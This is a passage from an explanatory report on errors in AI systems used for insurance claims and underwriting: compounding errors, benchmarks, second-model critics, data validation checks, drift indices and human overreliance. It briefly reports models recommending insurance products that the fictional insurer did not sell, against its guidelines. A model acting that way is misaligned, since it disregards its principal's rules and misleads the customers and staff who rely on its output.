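| Correct fact, wrong person or date | Carla's back surgery in 2019 | Find the sentence and see whose surgery it was |

A quick check could miss the error about the surgery because the letter does contain "back surgery" and "2019". An automatic search for matching text would miss it too.

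Which errors are most common depends on the model and on how developers use it. *ConstructCIE* (2026) tested models on extracting causes from reports of construction accidents. Invented text made up at most 3.7% of the errors by Qwen models, which far more often picked out the wrong passage. For one small Llama model, invented text made up 87% of errors under one extraction method and 29% under another. These figures don't show how often the models made errors, but they matter when choosing a check. Software that only checks whether the extracted text appears in the source would catch most of the Llama model's errors under the first method and almost none of Qwen's.

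An omitted fact is the hardest error to see because the summary contains no statement that a reviewer could check against the file, as it does when a fact is misread, invented or misattributed. If Carla's file has 80 pages and the summary makes 12 statements, a reviewer can check all 12 fairly quickly but has to read all 80 pages to find out what is missing, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Fluent prose also hides the gap, because a paragraph that moves smoothly from the accident to the treatment has no empty box marked "previous injuries" to prompt a question. If the reviewer then overlooks the January fall, the model's omission has led to an omission error by the reviewer.

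Sometimes a model replaces useful details with a vague statement. *After the Rush to Build* (Lomond, 2026) describes a medical form with a circled pain score of 7 and a ticked box for modified duties, which a model might reduce to "patient reports ongoing pain". That is true but doesn't help an adjuster decide what work the patient can do. The article is sponsored content for SiftMed, which sells software for reading medical records, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

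Lomond also points out that some systems condense their earlier summaries as new records arrive, so an adjuster who takes over a long claim may be reading a summary of a summary. If each rewrite kept 95% of the important facts, about 74% would remain after six rewrites. A later model cannot restore the lost facts unless it goes back to the original records.

### How small errors add up in one claim

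Deciding a claim takes many separate judgements, so a model that is usually right about each one can still get something wrong in most claims. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers in China, contains 3,780 synthetic car, property and health claims. The researchers divided each claim into true-or-false questions, such as whether the customer had deliberately withheld a fact, and asked six language models to answer them.

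The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 95.5% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 36.9% of the claims. The average claim had about 23 questions. If the errors were scattered at random, about 35% of claims (0.955²³) would have no errors, which is close to the actual result.

The six models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and right about both the decision and the amount in 48% to 73%. Human claims experts who judged a sample of about a tenth of the case families made the right payment decision 97% of the time. In roughly half to two-thirds of all cases, a model reached the right decision but answered at least one of the underlying questions wrongly. These wrong answers did not affect the decision, because the researchers asked for each in a separate request. In an insurer's system, however, another model might later use the stored answers,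 and an insurer that checked only its payments would not find the errors.

The researchers also changed individual facts in the claims, much as a new document might. Even when a model had got the original amount right and judged every affected question correctly, it got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of cases. An insurer that corrects a wrong field should therefore recalculate the payment and check it again.

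### An AI assistant for underwriters

The *UNDERWRITE* benchmark tests a language model that has to look things up and ask questions, as well as read. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, created a fictional insurer with its own rules and had 13 models assist a simulated underwriter on 300 tasks. There were six types of task:

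- deciding whether the insurer wants this kind of business at all
- recommending other insurance products
- deciding whether the applicant counts as a small business
- finding its industry code
- setting policy limits
- setting deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays.

The researchers deliberately made the work difficult. Some tools overlapped, several tables held different versions of the same industry codes, and the simulated underwriter gave no more than two facts at a time. For example, to decide whether an applicant was a small business, a model needed the applicant's 2012 industry code, but the main table held 2022 codes. The model had to convert the code through two more tables, then check whether the official limit for that industry applied to revenue or number of employees.

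Scores ranged from 30% for two of the models to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models used a tool incorrectly at least once in 32% of conversations, but the better models often detected the error and tried again.

Some models also recommended insurance products that the fictional company did not sell. On the product task, two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, did this 58% to 66% of the time. The products were common elsewhere in the industry, so the models had probably learned about them in training and did not follow the company's guidelines. Models also did worse when the right answer differed from what general knowledge of insurance would suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to 100% on the least surprising answers and 66% on the most surprising. This matters to insurers because their own underwriting rules are often what distinguishes them from competitors.

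A business also needs a model to be right every time it does the same job. The researchers ran tasks up to four times and counted a success only if every attempt was correct. By this measure, correctness fell by roughly 20% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed four times in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The measured drop was somewhat smaller, which suggests that the models repeatedly failed some tasks and reliably completed others. Running a task twice and comparing the answers would therefore reveal some errors but miss those that a model repeats.

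Newer models have not improved much on the best of these scores. The highest score on *SnorkelUnderwrite*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, is 91%, by GPT-5.4. Snorkel AI, which built the benchmark, has since archived it and introduced a harder version in which the evidence is incomplete and spread across sources. Grok 4.7 leads on the new version with 30.5%, and two other models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, are within half a point. The tasks are different, so the lower scores do not mean that models have got worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks last of 14 on the overall index in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, so a model's general ranking may be a poor guide to its underwriting. Snorkel AI sells expert-made data for developing and testing models, so it benefits from showing that models need such data.

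### When a second model checks the first

One response to these errors is to have another model look for them. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested this on 500 commercial underwriting cases. One model drafted a recommendation, a second searched it for errors and unsupported claims, and the first then revised its draft once. Both models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions.

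| Measure | First model alone | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with invented content | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Cases missing a key risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Risky applicants wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |

One restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, though its menu listed cocktails. The first model recommended standard terms, but the critic noticed the contradiction. On 30 files in which the researchers had planted contradictions, the first model caught 13 on its own and 27 with the critic.

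Even with the critic, the output omitted a key risk factor in 12% of cases, or about 60, although the decision was wrong in only about 20 cases. At least 40 recommendations were therefore right but based on an incomplete account of the risk. As in *InsClaimBench*, checking only the decisions would not reveal these omissions.

Human underwriters score 100% in the study only because their decisions served as the answer key. If an expert overlooked something and the AI did not, the AI's answer counted as wrong. Roy and Singh also report a human benchmark of 98% on the 150 complex cases, which implies three errors and is inconsistent with a perfect overall score. The 96% is best read as the AI's rate of agreement with a panel of experts. It also measures the AI's recommendations, not the decisions underwriters made after reading them.

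It is also unclear what the 500 cases contained. They came from a Snorkel AI dataset that appears to be the one behind *UNDERWRITE*. Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025) describes fictional applicants and says the underwriter has roughly the information that would fit on a short online form, such as the company's name, revenue and number of employees. It mentions no menus or inspection reports from applicants. When describing the dataset, Roy and Singh do not explain where the documents in their examples came from. They also did not test whether the first model would have improved by trying again without the criticism, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself.

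Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, found a similar benefit from splitting up the work. They tested 635 synthetic small-business applications, some of which lacked a fact needed for the decision. GPT-5.2 alone decided 77.6% correctly. A three-step system that looked for missing facts, fetched more data and checked the reasoning raised this to 86.5%, with the largest gains on cases that had missing information or needed several steps. Fetching the right pages of the underwriting guide without the other checks did not help (76.9%). The three-step system could consult outside data that the single model could not, so the extra checking accounts for only part of the improvement.

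#### Mistakes that both models make

A second model helps only if it can detect the first one's mistakes. If it catches 90% of the invented insurer's 400 wrong outputs a month, 40 remain. But if 200 of the 400 come from a faulty record that both models accept, and the second model catches 90% of the rest, 220 remain, more than five times as many. The error from Anna's outdated roof photograph would be among them if both models received the photograph without its date.

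Checking one model's answers with a model from another company may not catch its mistakes. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how insurance contracts applied to 58 scenarios, which gave 580 pairs of contract and scenario. All three models gave different answers from each other in only six pairs. The most common mismatch with the answer key was treating a claim as denied when the contract had no clause about the situation. The customer may get no money either way, so this mistake could matter less than it sounds. But if models trained by different companies tend to misread contracts in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

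False reassurances may also mislead models more than false alarms do. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others falsely stated that one was missing. The false reassurances lowered the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because they prompted the models to look for the check, and the models found it.

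Insurance summaries contain many reassurances, such as "no previous claims" or "no prior injury". If models treat these as they treated the notes on code, a critic that reads only the summary will tend to accept them. In Liu and Gao's experiments, telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and by half as much for another, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The equivalent in insurance would be to check a statement such as "no prior injury" against the original records before anyone uses the summary.

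A cheap model may not be good enough to check documents for errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. Qwen3-8B, a small model used without its step-by-step reasoning mode, found only 19% of the errors, and 84% of the errors it reported were false alarms. Larger models may well do much better, but an insurer that picks a small one to save money should first test it on documents with known errors.

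### When the document itself is false

Even a perfect reading does not help if a claimant has altered the document. A model may correctly extract $4,800 from a forged repair invoice, and a second model checking the invoice will get the same figure. Someone has to compare the invoice with evidence that the claimant does not control, for example by asking the garage for its own copy. A photograph is harder to check this way because there may be no independent copy. Investigators can examine the file's metadata, such as the date and camera, or search for earlier uses of the same picture. But messaging apps often strip out the metadata, and a search will not find earlier uses of a new AI-generated picture.

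Software can also look for visual signs of editing or AI generation, but its false alarms can outnumber the forgeries. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 claim photographs are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine photographs, so about 85% of the flagged photographs will be genuine. If only 10 in 10,000 are fake, that share rises to more than 98%. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever forgery is rare. A flag can justify asking for another photograph or sending someone to inspect the damage, but it is not enough reason to refuse a claim.

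## How can a business check inputs before a model acts on them?

A failed check shows only that an input needs attention. A suspicious photograph, for example, may be genuine. A business therefore has to decide in advance what to do when a check fails. Software can correct a value automatically when only one reading is possible, such as by removing the "A-" that many Austrians put before a postcode. If the customer or supplier knows the answer, the business can ask them. If the evidence conflicts, an employee has to weigh it, and the file should stay out of straight-through processing until they have done so.

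### Eight checks, in order

The cheapest checks run first because they need nothing beyond the file itself.

| Check | Catches | Misses | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Format and range | A roof age of 220 or -99 | A wrong age of 22 | Correct if only one reading is possible, otherwise ask |
| 2. Consistency between fields | A roof older than its house | Errors that fit the other fields | Ask whoever supplied the values |
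| 3. Agreement between independent sources | Anna's 2 years against the supplier's 22 | Errors that both sources share | Ask for evidence, then send to a person |
| 4. Match to this person or property | A stranger's claim, a neighbour's roof | A wrong fact in the right record | Send to a person |
| 5. Age of the value | A photograph from before the new roof | A recent value that is wrong | Fetch a newer value or ask |
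| 6. Link to the source document | An invented or misread figure | An omitted fact, a forged document | Read the document again, then send to a person |
| 7. Model's tested range | A thatched roof, if the model was tested only on tile and shingle | Wrong facts that look ordinary | Send to a person, who decides without the score |
| 8. Confirmation by the customer | Errors that hurt the customer | Errors that help the customer, facts the customer doesn't know | Ask for proof, correct the value and score the file again |

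The first two are rules that software can run on every file at almost no cost. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a library of such rules at Amazon and calls them "unit tests", after the small tests programmers run on their code. A rule can require that a field is never empty, that a number lies in a given range, that one date precedes another, or that one condition holds whenever another does.

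Placeholder values are hard to catch because they often have the right format. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with Austrian Post, gives the example of a birth date of 1 January 1900. This is a valid date, so a rule has to list it specifically. Rules that detect contradictions between fields are harder to write. Someone who confuses the Austrian cities of Linz and Lienz enters a real place name, so the mistake can be found only by comparing it with the other fields. But a rule that allowed only one place per postcode would reject correct addresses, since postcode 4232 covers nine municipalities.

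To get around this, Amazon's library trains a small model to predict one field from others, such as the country from the postcode and city, and warns staff if the predictions become less accurate than they should be. *Data quality in the insurance sector* (2026), an article by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, lists contradictions that insurers can look for, including claims above the coverage limit, mismatched start and end dates, and map coordinates that do not fit the postal address.

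Anna's file passes both kinds of rule if her house is more than 22 years old. The third check catches the error because Anna and the supplier got their figures in different ways. Agreement from a second supplier that used the same aerial photograph would add no evidence, but a building permit for the new roof would. The file should keep both values and their sources so that the disagreement stays visible.

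Matching software can check whether a record belongs to Anna by adding points for each detail that matches and subtracting points for each that doesn't. A matching full birth date or rare surname adds more points than a matching common first name. The insurer can accept records with high totals, reject those with low totals and send the rest to an employee, but only if the supplier passes on the details it compared as well as the record it chose.

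A value's age should be measured from the date someone observed the fact. A supplier may deliver a three-year-old photograph today, and a system that stores only the delivery date will treat it as new. The right age limit depends on how fast the fact changes. A building's construction year doesn't change, so it needs no limit. If owners replace their roofs every 25 years on average, about 4% of roofs change each year, and a three-year-old photograph is out of date for roughly 12% of houses.

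The link to the source document should lead to the page and line that a figure came from, so that an employee can check it in seconds. This requires the insurer to keep the original document. Gaut argues that companies which standardise incoming data too early find it difficult to verify what their AI tools decided, and he recommends preserving the raw data however messy it is. He also points out that software which turns scanned pages into text gives the data a structure but does not make it accurate.

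Unlike the others, the seventh check can fail even when every fact in the file is right. If nobody has tested the model on thatched roofs, its score for a thatched house is a guess. Simple limits on each field will catch the thatch but not an odd combination of ordinary values, and general-purpose tools for spotting unusual data tend to flag far too much. In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) tested one such tool, an isolation forest, on 63 sound datasets and 63 faulty ones. The tool raised a false alarm on 49 of the sound datasets and missed 12 of the faulty ones. Unusual data are often fine, so an insurer does better to list the kinds of house its testers covered and refer the rest to a person.

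Asking the customer is the last check because each question takes their time, and the earlier checks can show which facts are worth asking about. An open question ("How old is your roof?") gives better evidence than asking the applicant to confirm that it is 22 years old, because someone in a hurry may click "yes" without checking. The owner whose old roof passed as new may not correct the mistake, so in that case the insurer needs a permit, a recent photograph or an inspection.

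### What false alarms cost

Suppose the hypothetical insurer runs these checks on its 10,000 monthly applications. The checks catch 300 (75%) of the 400 files with an error that would make the output wrong, and let the other 100 through. They also flag 288 (3%) of the 9,600 good files, so about half of the 588 flags are false.

As with forged photographs, the share of flagged files that are actually good grows when faults are rarer. With only 100 bad files a month, it would be 80%. A business can easily reach a false alarm rate of 3%, because six unrelated checks that each wrongly flag 0.5% of good files will together flag about 3% of them.

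If an employee needs 15 minutes to resolve a flag, 588 flags take 147 hours a month, close to one full-time job, and the employee spends 72 of those hours on good files. Suppose the insurer made the checks stricter, so that they caught 90% of the bad files but flagged 10% of the good ones.

| | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad files flagged | 300 | 360 |
| Good files flagged | 288 | 960 |
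| Total flags | 588 | 1,320 |
| Bad files let through | 100 | 40 |
| Staff hours | 147 | 330 |

The original checks take about half an hour of work for each bad file they find. The stricter checks find 60 more bad files but take 183 extra hours, or about three hours for each additional file. That time is well spent if the error would leave a family without cover, but not if it would change the premium by $5. The calculation excludes the longer waits and needless questions for customers with good files, and it assumes that the employee resolves every flag correctly.

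An insurer can avoid some of this work by scoring a doubtful file twice, once with each of the conflicting values. Anna's house scores 81 with a 22-year-old roof and 46 with a two-year-old one, so the insurer has to find out which age is right. If another house scores 20 with one value and 25 with the other, the insurer will accept it either way and needs to find the right value only if the price depends on it.

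### Watching whole batches

Some faults are invisible in a single file but change the overall mix. To look for them, lenders and insurers often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bands, such as ranges of roof age, and compare each band's share in new data with its share in the data used to build the model:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

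Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means to add up the results for all the bands. Each band contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has risen or fallen. Suppose the insurer expects 50% of its houses to have roofs under 10 years old, but this month only 40% do.

| Roof age | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
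| Under 10 years | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 10 to 20 years | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 20 years | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

The usual alarm threshold is 0.1, so an index of 0.063 triggers no alarm, even though a tenth of the cases, or 1,000 houses a month, have moved from the youngest band to the oldest. If a supplier's error caused the shift, many of those owners may get the wrong price or be refused.

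The index is better at detecting large faults. If a failed join gave half of all houses a roof age of zero, the youngest band would grow from 50% to 75% of houses and the index would reach 0.27. If the join failed for only a tenth of houses, the index would be 0.01. It would not reach 0.1 until the join failed for about 31% of houses.

The alarm lines are conventions, and people disagree about them. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses rules of thumb with lines at 0.1 and 0.25, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, puts a significant change at 0.2. Neither convention accounts for the number of cases. With *k* bands and *m* new cases, chance alone produces an average index of about (*k* − 1)/*m*, even if nothing has changed. For three bands and the insurer's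 330 applications a day, that is 0.006, so a reading of 0.063 in one day is very unlikely to be luck. With ten bands and 50 cases, the chance average is 0.18, so an alarm set at 0.1 would go off by chance on most days.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed cutoffs with a statistical test that has known error rates. This helps with small batches, but in very large ones a test will detect shifts too small to matter, so staff still have to check the size of the change. They should also check which band caused it, because a small band can account for most of the total. A band that grows from 1% of cases to 5% adds 0.064, as much as the whole roof example, although far fewer houses have moved.

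Even a reliable alarm does not identify the cause of a change in the data. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit for marketing. Every customer then has one more credit enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. They also warn against monitoring only the average score, because two shifts can cancel out. If one faulty feed makes roofs look older and another loses past claims, the average may stay the same while individual prices are wrong.

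A steady index does not show that the model still works. The index compares the mix of inputs, not outcomes, so it cannot detect a new hail pattern that makes the same roofs fail sooner. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) also tested how each input individually related to the outcome, and concluded that such tests limit how large a hidden change could be but cannot rule one out.

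*CredWise* (2026) compared the loans used to train its model, which dated from 2007 to 2016, with later loans. The index for the share of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017, just under the first alarm line, to 0.331 in 2018. A lender that checked only whether the index had crossed the line would have had no warning in 2017. The researchers add that the shift alone does not show that the model had got worse.

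### What companies learned from running these checks

*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, by Breck and colleagues, describes a system Google built that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. One reason it was needed is that machine learning software tends to keep running when its data are strange. If a field is missing, an ordinary program may crash, which alerts someone, but a model usually still produces a score. The system compared records with a schema, which describes the type and rough limits of each field. It could also measure how far a field's distribution had moved, but alerts based on that measurement produced too many false alarms.

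At Amazon, Schelter and colleagues built software that suggests rules for checking data, based on a sample, to save people the work of writing them. On data about Twitter users, the software found ten languages in a tenth of the records and suggested a rule that accepted only those ten. The rule held for 99.1% of the remaining records but would have rejected people who wrote in Turkish or Hungarian. It was still useful, because the failures led the researchers to notice that the data contained two versions of the code for British English, "en-gb" and "en-GB". An insurer that based its list of valid roof materials on a sample could likewise reject rare ones, so someone who knows the business should review the suggested rules before the insurer uses them.

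Amazon's users also found it helpful when the teams producing and using data shared the same rules, which let the producers stop a faulty batch before sending it out. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that the Google and Amazon methods raised many false alarms on text fields at Microsoft. Its method instead learns typical patterns from a large store of company data.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of alarm fatigue, based on experience at Meta. Schema checks were necessary there, but most systems with them still had many data faults. Meta then encouraged its engineers to set an alert for any input whose share of filled-in values fell by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually gave up on the method.

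Its replacement, GATE, groups inputs that usually move together and raises an alarm only if a whole group behaves oddly. It also compares each day with several earlier days, so that an ordinary weekend is not mistaken for a fault. In tests on about a month of data from each of two Instagram systems, the share of alarms that were real was on average 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method. In another case, performance had dropped and engineers had spent several days searching more than 10,000 inputs for the cause. Most of those inputs had at least one odd statistic. The group that GATE ranked as oddest consisted mostly of audio inputs, and the cause turned out to be a sound bug.

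Few insurers need a check as elaborate as GATE. Shankar and colleagues suggest that simply checking for missing values may be better for a model with few inputs. GATE was also only meant to decide whether a batch was bad enough to spoil a retrained model. A video recommendation model and its viewers can tolerate many small errors, but an insurer also has to care about individual errors, such as incorrect roof data for one applicant.

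#### Newer systems

Recent research mostly uses AI to write the rules. *Auto-Test* (2025) learns from millions of tables what kinds of value belong together, then looks for values that do not fit their column. It selects rules so that the whole set stays below a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%. This is more useful than a limit on each rule, because false alarms from different rules add up.

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes data-checking rules as code. The code can then check any number of records without using the model again. The method's F1 scores on ten datasets ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, and it beat ED2, an established error detector, on eight. Three standard outlier tests never scored above 0.27, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

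Chen and colleagues had language models read both the data and the program that would use it. In one example, the program sends a message only when a booking is complete, so a missing email address matters only for complete bookings. They tested this on 1,500 combinations of a task and a damaged batch of data. The batch was safe for the task in 827 combinations and unsafe in 673.

| Method | False alarms on 827 safe cases | Missed among 673 faulty cases |
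|---|---|---|
| Rules suggested by Deequ, Amazon's software | 693 | 113 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 | 195 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

With GPT-5, the system wrongly rejected 14% of safe cases, compared with 84% for Deequ's suggestions, but it missed 45% of the faulty ones. Chen and colleagues rank this version first because it had the highest F1 score. An insurer more worried about missed errors than extra work might prefer the Gemini version. The comparison puts Deequ at a disadvantage because engineers are supposed to edit its suggestions. Language models also helped write the test tasks.

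Glock and colleagues use errors that have already got through to create new checks. Their system shows a language model a faulty record, asks for rules that would have caught the error, and discards those that fail to run, miss the error or flag good data. The model's first drafts of the rules were good at finding unwanted extra text in a field (F1 of 0.87) but poor at finding contradictions between fields (0.40). Telling the model which field was wrong, and how, raised the average score by 0.33, so it helps if staff record those details when they fix an error.

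Allowing more false alarms let the final rules catch more errors, but the trade-off varied widely between datasets. With no false alarms allowed, the rules covered at least half of the faulty records in four of five datasets. For tax records, accepting six false alarms raised coverage by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. For flight data, a gain of only 9% meant flagging another 6.7% as false alarms. An insurer therefore has to measure the trade-off on its own files. The researchers ran fairly small models on their own computers, so a business could do the same without sending customers' records to an outside company.

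### Data from suppliers

An error in a supplier's data can affect many businesses at once. In 2005 the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which supplies data for pricing workers' compensation insurance, found that its system had left out some payroll information for three years. According to Claims Journal (2007), insurers in Missouri reviewed about 51,000 policies and found that the error had affected about 21,000. The average refund was $121, but one business got back $107,259. An insurer that compared its prices with a competitor's might have missed the error, because both could have used the same faulty data.

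Suppliers also change their products. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) reports that the risks listed in a presentation to regulators included how quickly a system can change through drift or a supplier's update, and whether the insurer can test, challenge and override what it buys. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of any change to a unit, code, source or model version. Before switching, the insurer can then run the old and new versions on the same applications and review every file where the decision would differ.

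To find changes in a supplier's data that arrive without notice, an insurer can keep a list of, say, 200 houses that its own inspectors have visited and request the supplier's data on them every week. If a new fault corrupts 2% of records at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will be wrong (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), while the stability index would hardly move. The weekly check also catches errors that cancel out across a batch, because the insurer compares the data on each house with what it already knows about that house. It works less well for faults confined to one town or one type of roof, so the houses on the list should be as varied as the customers' houses.

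Milliman recommends continuous monitoring, extra checks after system migrations and large imports, and a full review at least every quarter. A quarterly review alone would be too slow to catch a broken feed. If the feed failed the day after one review, the invented insurer would process about 30,000 applications before the next.

Corrections need checking too, because a supplier may undo them. In an order against the credit bureau Equifax, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that Equifax generally let a deleted record return unless the new version matched the old one almost exactly. When a lender sold a disputed debt to a new collector, the collector could report it again under its own name. Equifax also let some suppliers send bulk files that overwrote information it might already have corrected.

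An insurer that corrects Anna's roof age should therefore store the correction with its evidence and check each new data delivery against it. If the supplier sends 22 years again, the software should keep the corrected value and alert an employee. The insurer also has to score her file again, since correcting the record does not change a decision already made. The Illinois General Assembly's *Dispute resolution and error correction* requires this for credit data. Insurers have 30 days after notice of a corrected record to reassess and reprice a current customer, and they must refund any overpayment.

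## How often do people accept AI outputs that are wrong?

Good input checks still leave errors for people to find. At the invented insurer, they let 100 of the 400 bad files a month through to the model. If the model scores one of those houses wrongly, the underwriter who reviews the file is the last person who can correct the score before the customer gets the decision.

Some of the early research on this problem came from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. Participants with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its instructions when they were wrong (commission errors). People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Skitka and colleagues concluded that participants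 had used the aid as a shortcut instead of looking carefully at the information themselves.

That experiment showed that overreliance happens. To find out how often, researchers also need to know what each person would have decided without the AI.

### What researchers count

In most of the recent experiments, participants first decide a case alone, then see the AI output, then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and 20 used this sequence. The researchers know the right answer, so if there are only two possible answers, every case falls into one of eight patterns, depending on whether the first answer, the AI output and the final answer are each right or wrong.

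| Count | First answer | AI output | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer |
| *b* | Right | Wrong | Right | The person kept a right answer |
| *c* | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both made the same mistake |
| *d* | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person thought again and corrected both |
| *e* | Wrong | Right | Right | The AI output corrected the person |
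| *f* | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person kept a wrong answer |
| *g* | Right | Right | Right | Both were right throughout |
| *h* | Right | Right | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer that the AI shared |

Two formulas cover the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

Switching to wrong advice = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Keeping a right answer = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The two always add up to 100%. Someone who ignores the AI completely gets a perfect score on both, so researchers also calculate *e* / (*e* + *f*), the share of a person's own mistakes that they correct after seeing a right output.

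None of these rates includes *c*, the mistakes that the person and the AI share. Suppose the invented insurer's underwriters decide its 400 wrongly scored applications before they see the scores. They get 150 wrong because they use the same outdated photographs as the model. After seeing the AI outputs, they switch to wrong advice on 50 of the 250 they had right, or 20%. But 200 customers (150 + 50) receive a wrong decision, so the underwriters have accepted half of the wrong outputs and their catch rate is 50%.

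Psychologists tend to care about the 20%, because it isolates the effect of seeing the AI output. An insurer should care at least as much about the 50%, because a wrongly refused customer is harmed even if the underwriter would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers disagree about which cases count as overreliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies included shared mistakes in their definition, ten excluded them, and two used a separate name for each pattern.

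A simpler measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI output, but it is a poor guide to whether people rely on AI sensibly. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. One reviewer accepts the 80 right outputs and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts all 20 wrong outputs and rejects 20 of the right ones. Both agree with the AI 80% of the time, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 40. Agreement also includes cases where people had reached the same answer before they saw the output.

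A business that stores only the AI output and the final decision can calculate how often reviewers agree with the AI, but not how often they accept wrong outputs. The override rate gives the same information, since reviewers who change 4% of outputs agree with the other 96%. Counting how often people change their minds after seeing the output is not much better, because it counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong alike.

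### Giving up a right answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had at most ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

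In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9%. These figures are low partly because about half of the trials had right advice, which made overreliance impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. These rates still include people who had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it, which means the rate given by *a* / (*a* + *b*) must be higher.

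Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful. That is possible, but the two groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, but the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when young people had far more experience of AI and its mistakes.

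Some of the evidence comes from doctors working in their own field. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. The paper gives a total of 330 clinicians, but the groups it describes add up to 314. Three of the experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance. The fourth, on spine X-rays, used a real model.

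The measure of automation bias is the ratio of right answers people gave up to right answers they kept. A value of 0.21 means people gave up roughly 21 right answers for every 100 they kept, or about 17% of the answers they initially had right. The table converts the results into approximate percentages this way.

| What the clinicians examined | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right |
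|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 17% | 66% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 70% | 23% | 49% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 2% | 87% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 16% | 17% |

The endoscopy results deserve the most weight, since that study supplied about 12,000 of the roughly 15,000 decisions. In the X-ray study, seven doctors looked at 12 images each, for a total of 84 decisions. The 2% for knee scans is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by radiologists' specialty and type of AI support gives values equivalent to about 6% to 18%, which cannot average 2%.

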